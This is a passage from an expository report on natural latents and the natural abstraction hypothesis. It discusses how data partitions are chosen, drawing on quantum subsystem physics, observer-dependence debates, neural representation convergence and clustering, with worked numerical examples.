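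X₀ therefore mediates between distant regions wherever we draw their boundaries. By the theorem about mediators, it determines every latent that is redundant over any such regions. However, X₀ is a complete state of the system, so it could determine many different latents. A commenter objected that the choice of boundaries is a free parameter. Wentworth replied that he hopes different choices will give approximately the same summary of X₀, at least when T is large enough. The theorem does not establish this.

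The hope is reasonable for well-separated regions in many magnets and gases, but it can fail even among the choices Wentworth allows. In the earlier example of a gas whose surroundings reset its temperature between noon and midnight, patches that are narrow in space and long in time have the pair of temperatures as their natural latent, while patches that are wide in space and short in time have only the constant. Both choices respect locality, and enlarging the patches without changing their shapes would not make their latents agree.

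### Moving dogs, and other things that are not patches

Many things that people have concepts for move from one fixed patch to another. Suppose a dog is equally likely to be black or white, and equally likely to be in either of two rooms at noon and again, independently, at one o'clock. Let the observables be the contents of the first room at the two times, each recorded as "empty", "black dog" or "white dog". They have 0.25 bits of mutual information, because the dog is in the room both times with probability 1/4, and then the colours match. But an empty room at one time is compatible with anything at the other, so only a constant is redundant, and no exact natural latent exists.

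If each observable instead covers both rooms, the dog's colour is an exact natural latent. The larger patches work because they always contain the dog, and there is only one dog. With several dogs, the scenes would share the whole collection of colours. To get a latent for one particular dog, we would want observables that show that dog at noon and the same dog at one o'clock, which means we must already be able to track it.

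A commenter on *The Lightcone Theorem* asked what makes a variable at one time an updated version of an earlier one. It is not enough for the earlier variable to cause the later one, largely determine its value and be of the same type, because by that standard Alice's newborn child would probably count as a later version of Alice.

One response is that different latents are natural over different parts of the world. A cat's genome is a latent over the cells of that cat, while the general features of cats are a latent over many cats across the Earth. Locality gives a reason not to combine the front of one cat and the back of another into a single observable, but a grid of patches doesn't identify which patches contain cats. Similarly, someone studying the word "dog" finds passages to compare by their text, not by their position in space.

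Continent-sized patches would each contain plenty of cats, but they would also share information about trees, roads, weather and much else, and a latent over them would have to account for all of it. Wentworth accepts something like this. The Lightcone Theorem is meant to lead to a latent that he describes as a whole bag of abstractions at a certain scale. Dividing that bag into separate concepts requires a further argument.

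Locality also does not determine how to divide the contents of a single patch. In the discussion that prompted the comment about voxels, a reader imagined three boxes of donuts. All three have the same proportion of large donuts, but only the first two have the same proportion of vanilla ones. Suppose each observable is a big batch from one box, and that none of the proportions is known in advance. The latent must include the vanilla proportion to make the first two batches independent, but we cannot infer that proportion from the third batch, so there is no strong natural latent. If we record only sizes, the proportion of large donuts is an approximate natural latent over all three batches. A donut's size and flavour are in the same place, so smaller voxels would not separate them.

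### Repeated records and branches of the wavefunction

The physicist C. Jess Riedel responded to Chan, Lang and Jenner that a similar problem arises in quantum physics. Measuring a quantum system seems to split its wavefunction, the description of its complete state, into branches, one for each outcome. Physicists have no agreed definition of a branch. Riedel looks for outcomes with records in many separate places, such as the measuring apparatus, the light from its display and the brains of people nearby. A good definition should give the same branches after any reversible operation within a region, but not after operations that mix regions. This matches the difference between recoding one block and mixing several blocks.

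*Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction* (Riedel, 2016) proves a theorem about several quantities that each have perfect records in two or more separate regions. Quantum quantities can be incompatible, meaning here that no division of the wavefunction into branches gives all of them definite values. The theorem shows that the recorded quantities are compatible, and together define a unique set of branches, if no two records of one quantity jointly overlap all the records of another.

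Having many records does not guarantee that the theorem's condition holds. In Shor's error-correcting code, which protects quantum information by spreading it over many particles, two incompatible quantities can each have arbitrarily many records. Each record of one quantity overlaps every record of the other, so the condition fails.

Riedel chooses a length and considers only quantities with at least three records, each small enough to fit inside a sphere of that radius and at least that far from the others. This guarantees compatibility even though each quantity is checked separately, which two such records would not be enough to do. Riedel acknowledges that nothing in the theory explains the length. Without it, an incompatible quantity might also qualify, because its records could be arranged in the same way on a much larger scale.

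Classical quantities can always have definite values together, so incompatibility is not a problem for natural latents over ordinary data. Riedel's theorem is relevant to them mainly because of what it has to assume. It takes the division of space into small sites as given and also requires a length scale, just as Wentworth's patches require a size.

Later proposals have not removed this difficulty. Riedel's *Wavefunction branches demand a definition!* (2025) discusses two that count the elementary local operations needed to turn one quantum state into another. Weingarten's proposal picks out a unique set of branches, but it contains an adjustable constant that appears to have units of volume. Taylor and McCulloch look for branches that are easy to tell apart but hard to make interfere, and a single wavefunction can have several incompatible sets of them. Riedel still thinks spatial locality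 is enough for a "quasi-unique" answer.

Riedel also describes a version of the problem that involves moving dogs. The most obvious subsystems are solid objects, but these form and later break apart. The appropriate variables and level of detail change as the universe cools or winter turns to spring, and physicists have no systematic way to choose them.

Even the independence of neighbouring regions is an idealization. *Subsystems (in)dependence in GIE proposals* (2025) notes that nothing guarantees an exact division into independent subsystems outside finite-dimensional quantum systems. This matters for quantum field theory, the usual framework for particle physics. *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025) responds to such problems by treating the algebraic relations between measurable quantities as real, rather than any particular division. These problems are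 probably minor for natural latents at everyday scales, since some error is acceptable.

### Do the laws of physics single out subsystems?

Wentworth takes space and time as given. A more ambitious approach would derive the division from the laws of physics alone. Physicists have studied this for quantum systems. For example, a system of ten qubits, each with two basic states, has a joint state with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 components, and the same system can be divided into ten qubits in infinitely many ways. Physicists call such a division a tensor product structure. It determines whether two parts are entangled, meaning that their joint state can't be described by giving a separate state for each part.

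Zanardi and colleagues (2004) show in *Quantum tensor product structures are observable-induced* that one can divide a system into parts by specifying which measurable quantities belong to each part. For a finite-dimensional system, this works under three conditions. Quantities from different parts must commute, so that measuring one does not disturb the other. The parts must have only trivial quantities in common. Together, the quantities of all the parts must generate every measurable quantity of the system.

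These conditions allow a great many divisions. *Symmetry, Structure, and Emergent Subsystems* (2018) describes an extension of the theorem in which one can choose quantities that give a known state any degree of entanglement possible for parts of the chosen sizes. This resembles the earlier construction that made any whole-number feature of continuous data into a natural latent. Only someone with absolute control over the system has this full freedom, because everyone else is limited to the quantities they can measure and manipulate.

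The laws of motion narrow the choice of partition. In quantum theory, the Hamiltonian is the operator that determines how the state changes over time, and its spectrum is the list of possible energies. *Locality from the Spectrum* (Cotler, Penington and Ranard, 2017) asks whether the spectrum alone determines a partition in which only small groups of parts interact directly. Most Hamiltonians have no such partition. For example, a Hamiltonian for ten qubits that interact at most two at a time has 436 adjustable coefficients, too few to produce every possible list of 1,024 energies.

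When a local division does exist, it is usually unique in a certain sense. Cotler and colleagues count two divisions as the same if the Hamiltonian has the same form in both, apart from changes of description within parts, the order of the parts and a mathematical reflection called transposition. Any other local description is a dual. They prove two theorems about classes of local Hamiltonians with a fixed, finite number of finite-dimensional parts:

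- If one Hamiltonian with the typical pattern of repeated energies has no duals arbitrarily close to it, almost every Hamiltonian in the class has only finitely many duals. The proof turns the existence of nearby duals into a condition on polynomials, and a polynomial is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere.
- If almost every Hamiltonian in the class has finitely many duals, even when its coefficients may be complex numbers, then almost all of them have the same number. A single suitable example with no duals therefore shows that almost none have any.

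The examples come from computer calculations. For ten qubits with pairwise interactions, the calculations show that almost all Hamiltonians have at most finitely many duals. For short chains in which every neighbouring pair interacts in the same way, 1,000 random trials found no duals, although the main statement of this result covers only six-qubit chains. Cotler and colleagues expect uniqueness to hold for larger finite systems. The theorems do not cover infinite systems. They also do not cover fermions (particles such as electrons) or gauge theories, which need a more general notion of a subsystem.

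There are also known exceptions, such as the one-dimensional quantum version of the Ising magnet. It has a dual description whose variables include whether neighbouring sites agree, much like the notes about the row of 100 sites, and its interactions are local in both descriptions. Cotler and colleagues also give a classical case in which locality does favour one description. Four particles on a line that interact only on contact are mathematically equivalent to two particles in a plane, but the interactions are local only in the description on the line.

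Uniqueness does not carry over to classical magnets if we look only at their energy. Suppose a large magnet has no external field, so its energy depends only on which neighbours agree. We keep the direction of site 1 and replace every other site's direction with a variable recording whether it agrees with site 1. Two neighbours agree exactly when their new variables match, so the energy still involves only individual variables and neighbouring pairs. If 95% of the sites point in the consensus direction, distant regions of the original magnet share that direction, which is 1 bit of information, while distant regions of the new variables share only whether site 1 is in the majority, which has an entropy of 0.29 bits.

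If any two sites may interact, the same rewriting works with an external field. A field acting on one site becomes an interaction with site 1, and interactions with site 1 become fields. Almost every classical magnet of this kind therefore has more than one description with only pairwise interactions. The magnet's changes over time can distinguish these descriptions, since flipping site 1 alters all the notes at once. Wentworth's appeal to causal structure is therefore stronger than an appeal to the equilibrium distribution, but the row of 100 sites showed that it is not always enough.

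### The same laws with different subsystems

Stoica (2024), in *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, objects that any method based only on the spectrum must give infinitely many divisions. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, makes the same argument by counting symmetries. For ten qubits, the reversible transformations that leave the Hamiltonian unchanged form a family with at least 1,024 dimensions, while those that leave a given division unchanged form a family with only 31. Some transformations must therefore change the division but not the Hamiltonian.

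This is compatible with the theorems of Cotler and colleagues, because those theorems count the resulting divisions as equivalent. They show that the interactions usually have only one local form, and many different sets of subsystems can interact in that form. The same distinction applies to *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum* (2024), which examines whether any Hamiltonian with a given spectrum is compatible with a given division into subsystems. Earlier work by the same researchers found solutions with only pairwise interactions, and these solutions survived small changes in interaction strength. Stoica also proves that for any two different divisions, some state is entangled in one but not in the other, so the choice has physical consequences.

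The choice of partition matters for classical natural latents too. Suppose that at every step, a bit x stays the same and a bit y flips if x is 1. At the start, both are copies of a fair bit A, so A is their natural latent. We could instead describe the system by the values x and y will have one step later. These new variables obey the same law, so the law gives no reason to prefer either description. But at the start the new variables are A and 0, so their natural latent is a constant.

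Stoica reports that Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio proposed a way in 2025 to break the tie by using the current state as well as the law. Their method works for a finite-dimensional system whose energies are all different and whose state has some component at every energy. Applying a suitable polynomial in the Hamiltonian to the current state then produces any other state, so the polynomials can label all the states. A table specifies how entangled each part should be with the rest in each labelled state. At most one division of the system into parts matches the whole table.

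Stoica replies that the choice of division is already contained in the table, and compares this to putting in the electron's mass by hand and then saying it emerged from the theory. Soulas and co-authors say they have found errors in Stoica's earlier proof, which Stoica denies. But the objection about the table doesn't depend on that proof, and it seems right to me. Almost all tables match no division, and the surest way to write down a consistent one is to start with the division one wants.

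Time creates a further difficulty. The evolution of an isolated system changes its state, but it is one of the transformations that preserve the Hamiltonian. A fixed recipe that uses only the Hamiltonian and the state must therefore move the subsystems along with the state. The entanglement between the subsystems would then never change, which contradicts experiment. To avoid this, one must either adjust the table over time in exactly the right way or apply the recipe at one special moment and keep the resulting division permanently.

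A recipe that redefined the observables at every moment so that their relations stayed the same would find the same natural latent for the two bits at every step. But the latent of x and y is A at the start, the constant after one step and A again after two. The recipe would also fail to show that a clerk who copies a record creates a natural latent between two pieces of paper.

None of this refutes Wentworth, who does not try to derive space from the laws. Once we can identify the same places at different times, we can say that x is here and y is there, and use their present values as the observables. But the argument then needs facts about where things are, in addition to the laws and the state.

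### Choosing subsystems by how well they can be predicted

In *Quantum Mereology*, Carroll and Singh (2020) use a different test to choose a division between a system and its environment. They want the system to behave nearly classically, which requires that certain states of the system stay almost unentangled with the environment and that a quantity such as position stay close to a predictable path. For each candidate division, they start with a localized, unentangled state and calculate how quickly entanglement grows and how quickly the position spreads out. They express both as entropies and pick the division that minimizes the larger of the two.

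Most Hamiltonians have no division that does well on this test. Carroll and Singh consider the existence of good divisions a special feature of worlds like ours, in which Schrödinger's cat ends up in roughly two branches rather than an astronomical number. The classical counterpart would be to prefer variables that one can predict without following everything else. For example, physicists can predict how the density and temperature of small regions of a gas change without tracking individual molecules.

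This test could exclude many contrived variables that mediation and redundancy allow. But it might not supply the patches Wentworth needs, because variables can be predictable without being redundant, and the most predictable ones may describe the whole system, like the total energy of an isolated gas. Carroll and Singh also fix the sizes of the system and the environment before comparing divisions. They think the procedure could probably be extended to choose the sizes too, but they do not attempt it.

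## Whether the observer's senses and aims fix the partition

If the laws of physics don't fully determine how to partition the data, the observer's senses or aims might. A creature's senses limit what data it has, and its aims affect which pieces of data it tries to relate to each other. The resulting partition would perhaps differ for each kind of observer.

This would bear on Wentworth's broader natural abstraction hypothesis. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, an index of writing on the subject, divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that the information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much simpler than the system itself, and that these simpler summaries are the concepts people use. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same concepts.

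### Pressure and a single molecule

The most direct discussion of the observer's role is Martín Soto's *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), a conversation with Wentworth. Soto suggests that people find pressure useful because they are themselves large-scale patterns and care about other large-scale patterns. Somebody who cared only about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for pressure.

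Wentworth replies that pressure would still be natural for this person. Suppose they want to predict the molecule's later position from data about the gas now. Pressure, volume and temperature summarize nearly everything that the present state reveals about the later state, which includes the molecule's position, so the same summary works for predicting that position. Wentworth allows an exception for somebody who cares only about, say, the tenth binary digit of the position. They can't predict it better than by guessing, so they don't need any abstraction.

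Soto thinks the problem goes further. Sorting the possible detailed states of the gas by pressure produces different groups from sorting them by the molecule's position, and knowing the pressure gives practically no information about where the molecule is. Soto calls each way of sorting a partition into macrostates. This report uses "distinction" instead, because "partition" here means the division of data into observables.

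Both are right, because Wentworth's argument is about mediation and Soto's worry is about something close to redundancy. Suppose a tube of gas is equally likely to be one or two metres long, and the molecule will later be equally likely to be anywhere along it. The earlier state gives no information about the later position beyond the length, so the length mediates between them. But the length can be inferred with certainty from the position only if the molecule is in the second metre, which happens a quarter of the time. On average, knowing the position still leaves 0.69 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the length. Redundancy therefore fails, and the two observables have no exact natural latent. If the length is already known, the earlier state and the later position are independent, and their natural latent is a constant.

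Wentworth next replies that observations determine which distinctions an observer can make, and that the observer can choose only to throw away more information. For a gas, the limited precision of any observation already picks out pressure, volume and temperature, because chaos makes finer detail useless for later prediction.

A rough calculation supports this. A molecule of ordinary air travels about 200 times its own diameter between collisions, so each collision multiplies a small error in its direction by about 200. An initial error of one part in 10²⁰ therefore makes the direction unpredictable after about nine collisions, or roughly a billionth of a second. Measuring the direction a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than three collisions, so observers whose senses differ only in precision should end up with the same summary of a gas.

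Soto then restates the position in terms of S, the set of distinctions that an observer's senses allow, and Wentworth agrees with the restatement. On this view, pressure, volume and temperature are natural abstractions because they keep almost all the relevant information in S. An observer with different senses has a different S and may need different summaries, so natural abstractions depend on the observer.

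According to Soto, a summary that has to serve the whole of S depends only on the observer's senses, while one that has to serve a particular variable the observer cares about also depends on the observer's aims. The tube shows that aims can affect a natural latent when the observer keeps only the molecule's position as the second observable and discards the rest of the later state. Soto adds that dependence on senses and dependence on aims should go together in creatures that evolved, because a mechanism for pursuing a goal the creature could not detect would be useless to it.

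### Agents that extend their own senses

Soto asks why goal-dependence does not worry Wentworth, who hopes to use natural abstractions to find and change an AI system's goals. A system that came to care about molecular patterns might reshape its concepts around them.

Wentworth answers with the example of a game whose players learn only near the end what counts as winning. Until then, it makes sense for them to gather information and resources and to build tools that would help with many possible goals. An agent with such aims benefits from learning many abstractions and from being able to learn others when it needs them. Wentworth claims that humans have this sort of general intelligence, and that the AI systems worth worrying about will have it too. If so, both could learn nearly all natural abstractions, and the AI systems will probably already have the most widely relevant ones, including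 the general properties of humans.

Soto's version of the argument concerns senses. People cannot see infrared light, but they can build a thermal camera and learn to use its pictures almost as easily as if they saw the heat directly. Each agent's set of distinctions grows in this way. Even the position of a single electron is worth tracking if someone's survival depends on it. Soto concludes that two capable agents will end up with similar sets of distinctions, whatever senses and aims they started with.

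The history of science clearly shows that instruments extend the senses, and the game gives a good reason to expect flexible agents to learn more than their immediate aims require. But neither Soto nor Wentworth derives how much two agents' sets will overlap, or how much the order in which they acquire their instruments will matter. Soto finds it reasonable to expect little lasting difference but would like to see quantitative arguments. Soto suggests that one could define a natural abstraction as a good summary for most observers on average, but this would be of little use if observers differed widely.

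The rules for adding data support part of the argument. Suppose two flowers from the same plant share a colour A and a scent B, which are independent bits. One observer can only see and another can only smell. With one flower per block, the first observer's natural latent is A and the second's is B, and neither latent determines the other. If each observer gets an instrument for the missing sense and adds its readings to the block for the right flower, both observers have the natural latent (A, B). In general, adding readings to existing blocks never makes a natural latent smaller, but it can leave the observer without one, for example if a more sensitive nose picks up traces of pollen that the two flowers share only imperfectly.

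A commenter on Soto's post objects that being able to learn any abstraction from the world is different from being able to understand another agent's abstraction, which may require layers of simpler concepts that the learner lacks. The commenter thinks the gas is a misleading example, since almost every aim leads to the same few variables. Richer environments may have a huge number of natural abstractions, and a limited agent learns only those that help it, so two agents that could learn the same abstractions may never do so. The commenter also doubts that anybody except a religious Jew would naturally arrive at the concept of a kosher animal, although an AI system might learn it to predict people.

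### How far the world limits the choice

Another commenter accepts that concepts depend on perception but denies that the world therefore allows any concept. One could define the centre of America as the point with half the population on either side, but hardly anything else depends on where that point is. Pressure affects many other things, so the commenter expects almost any mind trying to model the world to arrive at the concept.

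Soto replies that nobody denies that the world shapes concepts, but how strongly it pushes different minds toward the same ones depends on the details of our world. Soto argues that the appeal to wide effects is also circular. To say that pressure affects many important things, one must already have decided which things are important, and for any distinction one can construct just as many other distinctions that depend on it.

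A related discussion gave a physical reason to prefer some distinctions anyway. People call a continuous range of long wavelengths "red". Somebody could instead use the word for arbitrary wavelengths, such as 402, 505 and 780 nanometres, but applying it would then require far more precise measurements, which take more energy and memory. This seems a good answer to Soto's charge of circularity, since the energy and memory required do not depend on what anybody finds important. However, mediation and redundancy do not reflect this difference, because neither changes when somebody relabels a variable's values.

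### Cameras, pixels and honeybees

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues, contrary to Wentworth, that when different systems use the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike. The essay varies one feature of an observer at a time.

Harwood imagines two systems with the same goals in the same world, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white camera. The first may develop a concept of blue that the second lacks. Harwood suspects that for any abstraction, one could build a system that fails to form it because its senses are different.

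A toy game separates the effects of memory and aims. The board is a grid of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white, and the player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. One player scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. With unlimited memory, its program could list the right action for each of the 36 pixels. If limited memory forced the program to be short, it would probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". A second player has the same senses and memory limit but scores points for white pixels around the outer rim and black pixels in the inner 4-by-4 square. Its program would probably use "rim" and "middle" instead.

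Harwood's example from nature is the dance honeybees use to tell one another about flowers. Humans learned what it means only after years of study by people who specifically wanted to understand bees, which Harwood does not count as converging "naturally". If the hypothesis applies only to systems with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

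Replying in the comments, Wentworth fully accepts only the condition that the systems have mostly the same environment. Their senses may differ, though the more they differ, the more capable the systems must be before their concepts match. Humans could not perceive radio waves or ultraviolet light, but these became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Constraints and goals may differ too, as long as they reward general capabilities and the systems acquire them. Wentworth says that a failure to converge under different goals would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis.

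This makes the hypothesis more than trivial only if there is a way to recognize general capability without referring to the concepts a system uses. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss any system with strange concepts as insufficiently general.

Other commenters tried to weaken the examples. One put both of Harwood's players on the same board, where each would need the other's categories to predict the other's moves. Another pointed out that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, learned to speak through her other senses. These replies show that agents can acquire concepts that their own goals or senses would not have suggested. But the new concept in the first case describes the other player, and Keller had teachers who already used the concepts.

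Wentworth also thinks that the natural abstractions in any environment form a discrete set, so that a weaker agent uses some of them rather than slight variations on them. Over a fixed partition with at least two blocks, an exact natural latent is unique. But if observers' senses can differ, natural latents can vary continuously. Suppose one observable is the exact temperature of a room and the other is an alarm that goes off above some threshold. Whether the temperature exceeds the threshold is an exact natural latent, because both observables reveal it and it fully determines the alarm. Moving the threshold by a hundredth of a degree produces a slightly different latent. Anyone with a good thermometer can understand all of these latents, but the definition of a natural latent doesn't favor any one threshold.

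### Does temperature itself depend on the observer?

A more radical objection is that even thermodynamics depends on the observer's choices. Boltzmann's formula for the entropy of a gas counts the detailed states that fit its large-scale description. Because positions and speeds vary continuously, there are infinitely many such states, so a physicist must divide the possibilities into small cells and count those. The laws of mechanics do not determine how to draw these cells. If the physicist instead calculates entropy from the exact probability distribution, it never changes for an isolated gas. It rises only after the physicist blurs the distribution, a step called coarse-graining.

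The size of the cells matters little. Shrinking them all by the same factor adds the same amount to the entropy of every state of a given quantity of gas, so the differences in entropy between states don't change. But the exact entropy stays constant, and this does affect natural latents.

In classical mechanics, the exact state of an isolated gas at one time determines its exact state at any other time. The exact states at two times therefore contain the same information, and the natural latent over them is the complete state of the gas, down to the position of every molecule. The energy is an approximate natural latent over the two times only if the measurements are imprecise or an outside disturbance adds noise.

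Wentworth's argument from chaos assumes such imprecision, and all real observers have it. The calculation about collisions showed that the amount of imprecision hardly matters. So the energy's status across time depends on the observer, but differs little among realistic observers. Across space, no imprecision is needed, because distant chunks share little beyond their large-scale properties, however exactly one measures them.

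Temperature also has no single microscopic basis. In a simple gas, it corresponds to the average energy of the molecules' motion, but the radiation inside a hot oven also has a temperature, and it contains no molecules. This makes it hard to define temperature as one microscopic quantity, but natural latents don't need such a definition because redundancy allows a different function for each block. If a gas and the radiation around it are in equilibrium, one can calculate the temperature from the molecules by one rule and from the radiation by another.

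### Shared concepts or shared data?

AI systems offer a partial test of whether different minds converge. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis (2024), neural networks that learn from different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts that the networks' representations are becoming more alike but rejects this explanation. Researchers measure this likeness by comparing which items each network treats as similar, and in theory the networks converge on a statistic of how often things occur together in the source of their data. Neither the measurements nor the theory requires a reality beyond those statistics.

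Skeptics offer the simpler explanation that the networks learn from similar data. Image models learn from photographs that people chose to take, with cameras built for the light human eyes can see, and language models learn from what people chose to write. If both represent cars in similar ways, that may be because people photograph and describe cars in similar ways. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the data, but people also designed the instruments that collect these data and decided where to point them.

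Envisioning's entry on the Platonic hypothesis describes a December 2025 study in which Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues compared nearly sixty models trained on molecules, materials and proteins. The better models had similar representations of data that resembled their training data. On very different data, most models produced representations that carried little information. Convergence therefore extends to things far below the human scale, which counts against the idea that it only reflects everyday photographs and prose. But it weakens on data unlike the training data, as one would expect if shared data explained much of it.

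All of this is consistent with the theorem about Alice and Bob, which assumes that both agents have the same observables. But it doesn't confirm that networks use natural latents, because two networks can agree about which pictures are alike without either having a natural latent over separate parts of a picture.

### Useful abstractions and natural latents

In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, Wentworth (2025) distinguishes three possible reasons why agents prefer some concepts to others. The concepts may be guaranteed to translate between agents, the environment may preserve only certain information, or training may tend to produce similarly organized minds. Wentworth would like to show that all three lead to the same concepts but has not done so. The theorem about natural latents belongs to the first kind and the argument from chaos to the second. The arguments about general intelligence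 and the cost of precision concern which concepts a mind will find worth having, so they are closest to the third.

Harwood's two cameras are relevant to natural latents as defined, because they supply different observables. Suppose the data are two photographs of the same car. The car is equally likely to be blue or a red of the same brightness, and everything else about it is already known. The car's colour is a natural latent over the colour photographs, while the only natural latent over the black-and-white photographs is a constant.

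In the pixel game, by contrast, "top half" and "rim" are groups of pixels, and so possible blocks of a partition, not latents over the pixels. The game shows that aims can lead an agent to group its data in a particular way, but not that the natural latent over a given grouping depends on anyone's aims.

Suppose someone finds a finished board and doesn't know which of Harwood's two equally likely players made it. The two players' finished boards match in 18 pixels and differ in the other 18, which are the rim pixels in the top half and the middle pixels in the bottom half. If the board is cut down the middle, either side reveals who played. The two sides are also independent once the player is known, because the player determines every pixel. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent over the two sides, whether the finder wants black pixels, white pixels or nothing from the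 board.

A concept can also be an approximate natural latent before anyone has learned to measure it. Biologists inferred that trees of one species must share some hereditary information long before they could read a DNA sequence. If each observable is a group of trees, including their cells, the shared sequence is an approximate natural latent even for someone who cannot read it. It is not one over observables that record only what the trees look like, unless their appearance is enough to determine the sequence.

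Soto's set S does not fix the partition, even when instruments expand it, because it specifies only what an observer can tell apart. The two observers who have both learned to detect colour and scent now have the same data, and their four readings are related in the same way as the clerk's four records. If one observer groups the readings by flower, the natural latent is (A, B), but if the other groups them by sense, it is the constant.

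An observer's aims can give it a reason to choose one of these groupings over the other. It has a reason to compare flowers if it wants to know what the next flower will be like, and to compare the two senses if it wants to know whether colour predicts scent. A general agent of the kind Wentworth describes would want to know both, so it would have reason to use several partitions and could use a different natural latent for each.

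## Whether the partition can be found from the data

Wentworth and Lorell define natural latents over a list of observables that is already given. If neither physics nor the observer fully determines that list, perhaps a procedure could determine it by searching the data for divisions that give good latents. The procedure must not rely on the concepts it is supposed to find, but the standard example of dogs seems to do so.

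### Defining dogs in terms of dogs

In that example, the general properties of dogs are a natural latent over large random groups of dogs. But somebody has to pick out the dogs before grouping them, which seems to require the concept that the latent was meant to supply. A commenter objected that if we can define "dog" only by first collecting all the dogs, we have left out part of the explanation.

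Wentworth replies that a circular definition is harmless if its two halves are different equations. If we define y as 2x and x as y/2, the second equation only repeats the first, and any value of x works. But if we define y as 2x and x as y − 3, there is exactly one solution, x = 3 and y = 6, even though each definition refers to the other.

Clustering algorithms, which group similar items, solve a pair of equations like this. One equation gives each item's membership in terms of the clusters' properties, and the other gives the clusters' properties in terms of their members. A common algorithm guesses the centre of each cluster, then assigns every item to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its members, repeating these two steps until nothing changes. Wentworth accepts that there may be several solutions, but expects them to form a small, discrete set.

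Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of male dogs, female dogs, male cats and female cats, described by ten yes-or-no features, of which seven differ between the species and three between the sexes. If we ask for two clusters, exactly two divisions are stable, one by species and one by sex. The division by species fits better, because the average squared distance from an animal to the centre of its cluster is 0.75, against 1.75 for the division by sex. But an algorithm that starts with the division by sex will stay there, because every animal is closer to the average for its own sex than to the average for the other.

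Wentworth and Lorell find natural latents in both halves of the calculation. Whether an animal is a dog is a latent over its features, since it can be inferred from many different features, which are roughly independent given it. The general properties of dogs are a latent over groups of dogs. The first latent requires a partition of an animal into features, and the second requires a partition of the dogs into groups. Clustering can identify which animals are dogs, as the second partition requires, but it needs a list of the animals and their features to start with.

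### Which features to compare

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the list of features hardly matters, because we would find the same cluster of dogs from their genomes as from their faces, fur and barks. The commenter answers that we know to look at genomes, fur and barks only because we already know what dogs are like. We could have used endless other features, so the argument moves the choice from objects to properties. Wentworth concedes that solving the two equations leaves the choice of features open, and relies on the clusters being robust to that choice.

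Robustness helps only once there is a pool of features to draw from. If 25 of the 30 features in a pool differ between species and five between sexes, and we draw ten at random, the division by species fits best more than 99.8% of the time. Someone who studies hormones might start with a pool where the numbers are reversed, and would find the division by sex just as robust.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about natural kinds, the groupings that supposedly exist in nature regardless of anyone's interests. HLRS's *Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a post about a debate between Watson and Sterkenburg, suggests settling for the claim that some clustering algorithms can construct some clusters. Someone else must then decide whether these are natural kinds. Watson accepts that clusters need support from other methods, such as checking whether survival times differ between proposed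 subtypes of a disease. A similar check would help with the animals, since a division that predicts many features left out of the clustering is better supported than one that predicts only a few. But someone must still choose which features to leave out and test.

Adragna points out that every collection of dogs has its own shared properties, so even a complete list of dogs would not determine a single latent. For example, the latent for the grey dogs with three legs is "dog, grey, three legs". Twenty dogs form more than a million collections, and no system could learn a latent for every collection in the world, so Adragna asks for a principle that selects some of them. Clustering provides part of such a principle, because grey, three-legged dogs will not form a stable cluster of their own unless they also resemble one another in other ways.

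### Splitting the donuts

Rimon, the reader who imagined the three boxes of donuts in the discussion of locality, raised a related problem. Rimon asked why, under the theory, the boxes should have no natural latent when they plainly have something in common.

Let S be the proportion of large donuts, F the proportion of vanilla in the first two boxes and G the proportion of vanilla in the third. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each be high or low with equal probability, independently of the others. A big batch from each box then gives, to a good approximation,

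X₁ = (S, F), X₂ = (S, F), X₃ = (S, G).

Only the first two batches share F, which rules out a strong natural latent. One reply to Rimon proposed splitting each observable into a size and a flavour. The three sizes then have S as their natural latent, while the three flavours have none, although F is a natural latent over the first two. People often compare objects along one dimension at a time like this, for instance grouping billiard balls with planets by shape, or with other manufactured things by origin.

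The reply notes that this could go too far, because one might be able to split almost any set of objects in a way that produces a latent. In the exact case, one always can. If we reduce every observable to the part they all share, that part is their natural latent. This latent is trivial only when the observables have no feature in common.

The writer wanted a procedure that would find "tree" in 1,000 examples of trees, but would find nothing in a mix of 200 examples each of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers. A procedure that accepted any shared information would fail this test, because almost everything is slightly correlated with everything else. One suggested remedy was to compare the information we keep with the information we discard, and to reject latents that cover too little. In the donut example, S accounts for one of the two bits in each observable.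 But if somebody also weighed every donut to the nearest milligram, S would become a much smaller fraction of the data, even though what the boxes had in common would not change.

### Searching over every partition

Rimon suggested a more ambitious search, in which a program would go through every way of selecting data and dividing them into chunks, look for a natural latent over each, and keep those that score highest on some measure of usefulness. Rimon thought capable agents might all find something like this worthwhile, whatever their goals.

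An exhaustive search is impractical for all but the smallest datasets, since 20 records have more than 50 trillion partitions even if we use all the data every time. A good shortcut might solve that problem, but the measure of usefulness is harder to supply because it can determine the result. With the clerk's four records, a program that looked for the most informative latent would choose 13/24 or 14/23 and return (A, B). A program that looked for the blocks that depend least on one another would choose 12/34 and return the constant. Both measures are reasonable, but the first suits someone who wants to predict one block from another and the second suits someone who wants to study the blocks separately, so the choice between them still depends on the observer's aims.

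### Trees and kinds of tree

We can sometimes learn how to regroup the data from a failure to find a latent. Ruthenis gives the example of trees. Firs share many properties that acacias lack, and vice versa. If a latent contains only the properties of trees in general, the firs are still dependent on one another given that latent. If it also includes the properties specific to firs, it cannot be inferred from an acacia. A mixed collection of individual trees therefore has no strong natural latent.

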